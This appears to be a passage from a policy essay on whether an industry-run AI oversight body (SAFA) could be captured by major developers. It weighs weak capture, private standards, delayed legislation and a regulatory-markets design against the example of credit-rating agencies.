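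The same protections make it harder to correct a body the industry has captured, because they would also prevent a president from removing governors who were too close to Google or OpenAI. American courts have pushed towards stronger government control, so Congress could not simply design the most independent board possible.

Supporters of an AI body can fairly answer that the government was able to pressure developers without one. Published tests would at least give a company something to compare its treatment with, which the export controls of June did not. If its model failed a test that a competitor's model passed with no better results, a judge could see the unequal treatment.

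But those controls were an emergency measure, and the government lifted them after negotiations. A permanent supervisor would have some influence over every major release. An AI body would therefore probably make arbitrary treatment easier to challenge but also give officials more opportunities for it. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on the courts and on who is president, which a statute cannot determine.

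### Could a captured body still be better than none?

A body can serve its largest members and still make the public safer. For example, it might keep out a few competitors but also require every member to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, fix any problems the tests reveal, and report serious incidents. Customers would pay more and have fewer models to choose from, but the public could still be better off if the tests prevented even one catastrophe. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of outcome weak capture.

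Two related arguments support this view. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the most promising "second-best" when practical constraints rule out ideal governance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks that competition makes worse. But Mueller and Yoo are defending voluntary standards that emerge from an open process with many participants, and a compulsory body controlled by three companies would lack most of the features that make their case persuasive.

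The argument also works only for capture that adds rules. If the members weaken the tests or prevent their enforcement, the public gets little safety in return for the lost competition. It could even be worse off than without a body, because customers and legislators would rely on certificates that meant little, as investors relied on triple-A ratings. Google wants FARO, its proposed regulator, to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", and Gondwe fears that this would make caution look like a threat to American competitiveness. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

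The alternative to SAFA may also be a law rather than nothing. Congress has three serious bills before it, and a functioning industry body would give reluctant legislators a reason to wait. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. If SAFA delayed a strong law by several years, its tests would have to be good enough to make up for the delay.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose another private design in *Regulatory Markets*. They worry that governments that rely on industry for technical standards will leave decisions about values to people whom voters cannot hold accountable. In their scheme, the government would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this proposal also comes partly from a company it would regulate. Competition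 would keep any one regulator from controlling the whole industry, but the regulators would be competing for the developers' business, much as credit-rating agencies competed for issuers' business. The government would have to be willing to revoke a lenient regulator's licence.
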